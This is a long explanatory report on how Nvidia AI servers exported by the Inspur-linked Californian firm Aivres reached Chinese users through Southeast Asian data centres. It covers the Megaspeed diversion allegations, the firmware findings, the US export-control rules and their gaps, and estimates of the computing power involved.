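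Culper believes the money came from Alibaba. In June 2024 Speedmatrix gave another Singapore company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a claim over its equipment as security. Apex had repaid $1 billion to Alibaba and borrowed more than $1 billion from two related companies. It also paid out over $4.2 billion after March 2025 "for services to be performed". These filings show that Apex had financial ties to both Alibaba and Speedmatrix, but they do not show that Alibaba made the deposits at Megaspeed. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares and stood to gain if investors believed that Alibaba had made them.

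Nvidia has said that Megaspeed's owner is based outside China and has "no China shareholders". But C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. Even if Nvidia is right about the shareholders, a Chinese customer could have financed the purchases through loans or advance payments. That would fit a rental business like Indosat's, in which the future user commits before the operator buys the servers.

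Megaspeed has also been accused of physically diverting servers. Bridge Data Centres, which had rented space to it, reportedly dropped it as a tenant in April 2026 without giving a public reason. A source told the short seller Culper that Megaspeed had diverted the real hardware and installed dummy servers there, which would make the data centre look full to inspectors. The claim rests on that one anonymous source. American prosecutors had described a similar use of dummy servers in March 2026, when they charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro with smuggling.

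### Servers that reached China

The evidence is firmer for a Blackwell rack at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed, but it does not involve Aivres. Shuoyao, which runs the site, had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

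Gigabyte said it had sent the rack to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it got from there to Shanghai is unconfirmed. The case shows that a machine lawfully delivered to Malaysia can still leave the country, but it is not evidence that any of Aivres's servers took the same route.

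C4ADS identified 50 other shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, around a quarter of 1 per cent of Aivres's exports to the region. Smugglers try to keep their shipments out of the records, so the true amount is probably much larger.

The New York Times also described a route to Inspur's home city. A Chinese company called Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, according to Liberty Times. More than 1,500 of them had prices typical of advanced AI equipment. Maginfra has no disclosed corporate connection with Inspur, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur.

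The newspaper found that Chinese universities, including some that do defence research, had sought or obtained servers built by Maginfra and Inspur with advanced chips. In November 2025 Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a unit of a Chinese state-owned bank. William George, research director at ImportGenius, said it was hard not to think of a state-backed network for evading export controls. Maginfra did not reply to the newspaper's questions.

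Unlike Indosat's racks, Maginfra's servers entered China. Whether that broke the law depends on which chips they contained and whether anyone had a licence to send them. A high price suggests a powerful machine but does not identify the chip. The *Liberty Times* summary also does not trace these servers to Aivres. The address and the former employees suggest that Maginfra and Inspur have close ties, but do not prove that Inspur controls Maginfra or received the servers itself.

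### Kaytus and the AMD firmware

In November 2026 Hunterbrook Media, an investigative outlet, reported a technical link between Aivres, Maginfra and IEIT Systems after comparing their firmware, the built-in software that starts a server's processor before the operating system loads. IEIT Systems had published updates for its AMD-based servers containing at least six versions of AMD's firmware that were newer than the company's March 2025 listing. The latest update was from 19 October 2026.

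Hunterbrook found almost the same firmware in files for servers from Aivres, Maginfra and Kaytus, a server maker in Singapore. The files were 99.94 per cent identical, according to China Money Network. Kaytus's connection with Inspur is much better documented than Maginfra's. Kaytus's audited accounts list IEIT Systems as its ultimate holding company, while Hunterbrook found no company records linking Maginfra to IEIT Systems.

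The similarity suggests that the four companies used a common source, which may simply be AMD. Every manufacturer of AMD servers builds on AMD's startup code, so the 99.94 per cent figure means little unless we know how similar unrelated manufacturers' files are. Hunterbrook suggested that IEIT Systems could have got the code through an affiliated seller, but did not confirm this. EconoTimes' *AMD Firmware Appeared in Updates From China-Listed IEIT, Report Says* (2026) points out that Hunterbrook also did not establish whether AMD had supplied the code directly or whether the transfers were licensed.

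Hunterbrook also spoke to an operations manager at Aivres, whom it identified only as "John". He said the company shipped to China and neighbouring countries but would not name the destinations. If he was right, Aivres exported beyond Southeast Asia. But he did not say what it had sent to China, where Aivres could lawfully sell many ordinary servers to companies not on the Entity List.

Hunterbrook had a financial interest in the story because its affiliated fund, Hunterbrook Capital, had a short position in AMD when the report appeared. AMD's shares fell 7.7 per cent that day. Faisal (2026) reports in *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching* that AMD rejected the allegations and Hunterbrook conceded that it could not prove an export violation. Reuters could not independently verify the findings.

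The firmware also does not show how IEIT Systems kept getting ordinary processors after March 2025. Manufacturers update firmware for machines they sold years ago, so a new version can run on a processor that IEIT Systems bought before its listing.

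## What did enforcement miss, and what has changed?

US officials could have stopped Chinese companies from using Aivres's servers in Southeast Asia at three points: when Nvidia sold the chips, when Aivres exported the servers, and when the operator rented them out. For most of the period in which Aivres shipped its $5.6 billion of equipment, exporters believed they needed no licence at any of these points. BIS has since tried to close the gaps, with mixed results.

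### Companies the blacklist did not name

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to close the gap that had kept IEIT Systems off the Entity List for two years. Its 50 per cent threshold counts indirect as well as direct ownership, as Asia Times explains. Under the rule, a supplier has to find out who owns a customer as well as search the list for the customer's name.

The rule probably would not cover Aivres, because Inspur reportedly owns 33 per cent of it. Even if Culper is right that IEIT Systems owns all of Aivres, the rule applies to foreign companies, and Aivres is Californian. The rule is more likely to cover Kaytus, a Singapore company whose accounts name IEIT Systems as its ultimate owner.

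But the Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to trade talks with China. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, also for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The rule has in effect become a negotiating tool, and suppliers cannot know whether it will apply in February 2027.

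### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

Many Chinese companies that want Nvidia's chips, including ByteDance, are not subsidiaries of a listed firm, so the Affiliates Rule would not affect them. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on such buyers. According to Asia Times, sellers need an export licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies wherever the buyer itself is located, and even if the parent is not on any list.

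The October 2023 chip rule already contained a similar requirement. BIS probably restated it because the law had become confusing. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. That left it unclear whether the parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

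The guidance hardly affects the Aivres trade. Nvidia's sales to Aivres in California are not exports, whoever owns Aivres. Aivres does export to Indosat and Megaspeed, but Indosat is Indonesian and Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has Chinese shareholders. Whether the guidance applies depends on who buys the servers, and INF Tech only rented them. The guidance would have applied if Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, had bought servers itself.

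CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies another Nvidia customer, besides Aivres, with Chinese owners. RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, belongs to a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, according to ChinaTechNews's summary (2026) of the investigation. It became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. The servers contain Nvidia's B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

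### Renting chips abroad

The measure that does reach Aivres's business is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Such a rule applies at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule controls the hardware based on how a data centre will use it. This is more exact than some news reports, which describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

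An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries. BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up over all the chips that such customers can use. About 760 H100s reach that threshold, at about 15,832 TPP each. The Blackwell chips in the GB200 racks have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, are enough. The 32 racks in Jakarta total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold.

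BIS anticipated some obvious ways around the rule. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work between several small sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys servers for local banks and later decides to rent them to ByteDance, it may need a licence for the change, even though the servers do not move.

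A separate part of the rule will probably matter more to Aivres. It requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion, regardless of who the final user's customers are. Transactions are exempt if the recipient or end user is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports them. The operators that receive Aivres's servers are in Malaysia and Indonesia, so its own location in California does not exempt those sales, and most of its known trade now needs a licence.

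The rule has less power over chips that are already abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that has all the servers it wants might accept that risk, but one that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation probably would not. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deals of this kind "significant but contestable". Those assertions could expose the Jakarta arrangement to a legal challenge, even though export lawyers thought it lawful.

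Nvidia responded quickly by telling Dell and Supermicro to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026). These are presumably the four countries named in the rule. Nvidia had already been tightening its checks on server makers because of the Supermicro smuggling cases, as *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reported in July. It is unclear whether Nvidia also told Aivres to halt these shipments.

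### Two bills in Congress

The November rule applies only when hardware is moved or transferred outside the United States. It does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips are not exported. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over the internet. Republican senator Dave McCormick, who supports the bill, argues that BIS has no authority under current law to require a licence for such use. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. In September it was still waiting for the Senate, according to Asia Times.

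The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. That might have alerted Gigabyte when its sample rack left Malaysia for Shanghai, but it would have made no difference in Jakarta, because the racks there were at the location listed in the paperwork. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, but by September neither the full House nor the Senate had passed it.

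### The Megaspeed and Aivres inquiries

The Megaspeed case suggests that officials failed to act on existing rules, in which case new ones would not have helped much. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang. These dates come from a government statement reported in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

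The Commerce Department's chip inquiry suddenly stopped late in 2025, when investigators were months into the case, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Commerce reportedly transferred the inquiry to the Justice Department, which changed its course after Nvidia representatives had spoken to Commerce officials, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). On 19 November, House Democrats opened their own inquiry into Nvidia's influence, as AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports. The press has reported both the contacts and the halt, but lawmakers are still trying to establish whether one caused the other.

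The no-sell list also may not have stopped Nvidia's partners from selling to Megaspeed. Culper's trade data on Aivres's sales to Speedmatrix cover the period through January 2026. If a substantial share of those servers arrived after June 2025, Aivres, one of Nvidia's highest-ranked partners, kept selling to Megaspeed after Nvidia had stopped.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026). By then the case had become a political scandal, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged a close personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive. BIS listed seven companies in all, including Speedmatrix and Apex, and said they posed a significant risk of diverting advanced chips. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted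 chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia*. Singapore is investigating separately.

The listing means Aivres can no longer supply its largest known customer without a licence. The federal officials looking into Aivres's business have announced no charges or findings. In late November, Aivres itself was still off the blacklist and an "elite" Nvidia partner, according to ChinaTechNews.

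Putting Aivres on the Entity List may be harder than some of the company's critics assume. In its notice on the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its legal authority as covering a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is an American company. BIS has other tools, such as taking away Aivres's right to export, but for that it would have to prove a violation, which a listing does not require.

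Mishel Kondi, an analyst at C4ADS, responded to the CBS findings by calling for "properly resourcing the enforcement bodies". More investigators would presumably help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) trace owners and inspect data centres. But a staff shortage does not explain why Commerce dropped a case it had already spent months on, and the history of the November rule also points to disagreement within the government. BIS normally drafts such rules itself. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

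Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, inferred that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had spent months pressing for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way. Both remarks appear in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Bessent was a party to the dispute, but the press release is hard to explain if Commerce had wanted the rule.

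### How large was the Aivres trade?

Dollar values are a poor measure of the computing power involved, because one Blackwell chip does the work of several older ones. Total processing performance (TPP) allows a rough comparison. The estimated 69,000 Blackwell chips in Aivres's exports have a combined TPP of about 2.8 billion.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because few smuggling operations come to light. SemiAnalysis has a much higher figure, apparently for a longer period. It says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The number of chips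 depends on how much power each model uses. At about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 1.7 per Blackwell chip, including the rest of the server, 1.5 gigawatts would run between 0.9 and 1.2 million chips.

| | Chips | Combined TPP (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres's Blackwell exports, April 2024 to February 2026 | about 69,000 | 2.8 |
| H20s sold in China in 2024 (SemiAnalysis) | over 1 million | 2.4 |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 (Grunewald and Fist's median, if all were H100s) | 140,000 | 2.2 |
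| Restricted chips that reached China (SemiAnalysis) | 0.9 to 1.2 million | 19 to 36 |

By TPP, the Californian company Aivres sent slightly more computing power to Southeast Asia than Nvidia lawfully sold to China as H20s in 2024. Chinese companies may not have used all of it, and the H20 is better at running models than its TPP suggests. Even so, the Aivres trade was large for a single channel.

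Aivres's amount is equal to between 8 and 15 per cent of SemiAnalysis's total for China. The two amounts overlap little, if at all, since most of Aivres's servers seem to have stayed in Southeast Asia. Neither can be converted into a share of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, which also includes the A100s, A800s and H800s they bought before the limits changed, chips made by Chinese firms, and capacity they rent from other operators abroad.

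### The dispute over tighter rules

Supporters of tighter controls come from both parties. They argue that the United States wants to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, and that a model trained in Jakarta is as useful to a company in Shanghai as one trained in China. The Democratic senator Ron Wyden said foreign countries should not be able to get round export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet".

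SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may respond to the rule by training models inside China and using overseas data centres mainly to run them, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If so, the rule could increase demand for smuggled chips, over which Washington has no control. Washington could give the operators in Southeast Asia 90 days to obtain a licence because they are known companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but it cannot set a deadline for the unknown owner of a smuggled server.

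Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump to allow some direct sales to China, arguing that American companies could hold back their Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad, TechSpot reports. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Alibaba says it is relying on its own chips to soften the long-term effect of the limits on remote access, which is consistent with Huang's argument.

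But Alibaba also expects its AI revenue to grow more slowly in 2027 and to speed up again only by 2028, so its own chips do not seem ready to fill the gap. Access to Nvidia's products has not stopped Chinese companies from developing alternatives. A columnist for the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, quoted by Asia Times, thinks Aivres helped Inspur buy time to move to Chinese chips. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted purchases of the H200 when Washington was willing to allow them. Looser American rules might therefore bring back fewer sales than Huang hopes.

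Others object that overseas cloud use was lawful and ordinary. A columnist in Shandong, also quoted by Asia Times, points out that cloud computing exists to separate hardware from its users, and that Chinese technology companies announced many of these deals openly. The countries that host the data centres also have a grievance, because an Indonesian company with no Chinese customers now needs an American licence for its chips, while a nearby American competitor does not.

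Openness is a weaker defence of the largest deals, since Megaspeed did not name the source of its $2.9 billion in deposits. But the complaint about Indonesian companies is serious, and the answer depends on how well Commerce handles applications. A good licensing system would approve local users quickly and refuse fronts for Chinese users. In a letter of 12 November 2026, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and the House Ways and Means Committee alleged that Commerce had approved H200 sales to Chinese companies with government and military ties, including some with no physical presence at their listed addresses.
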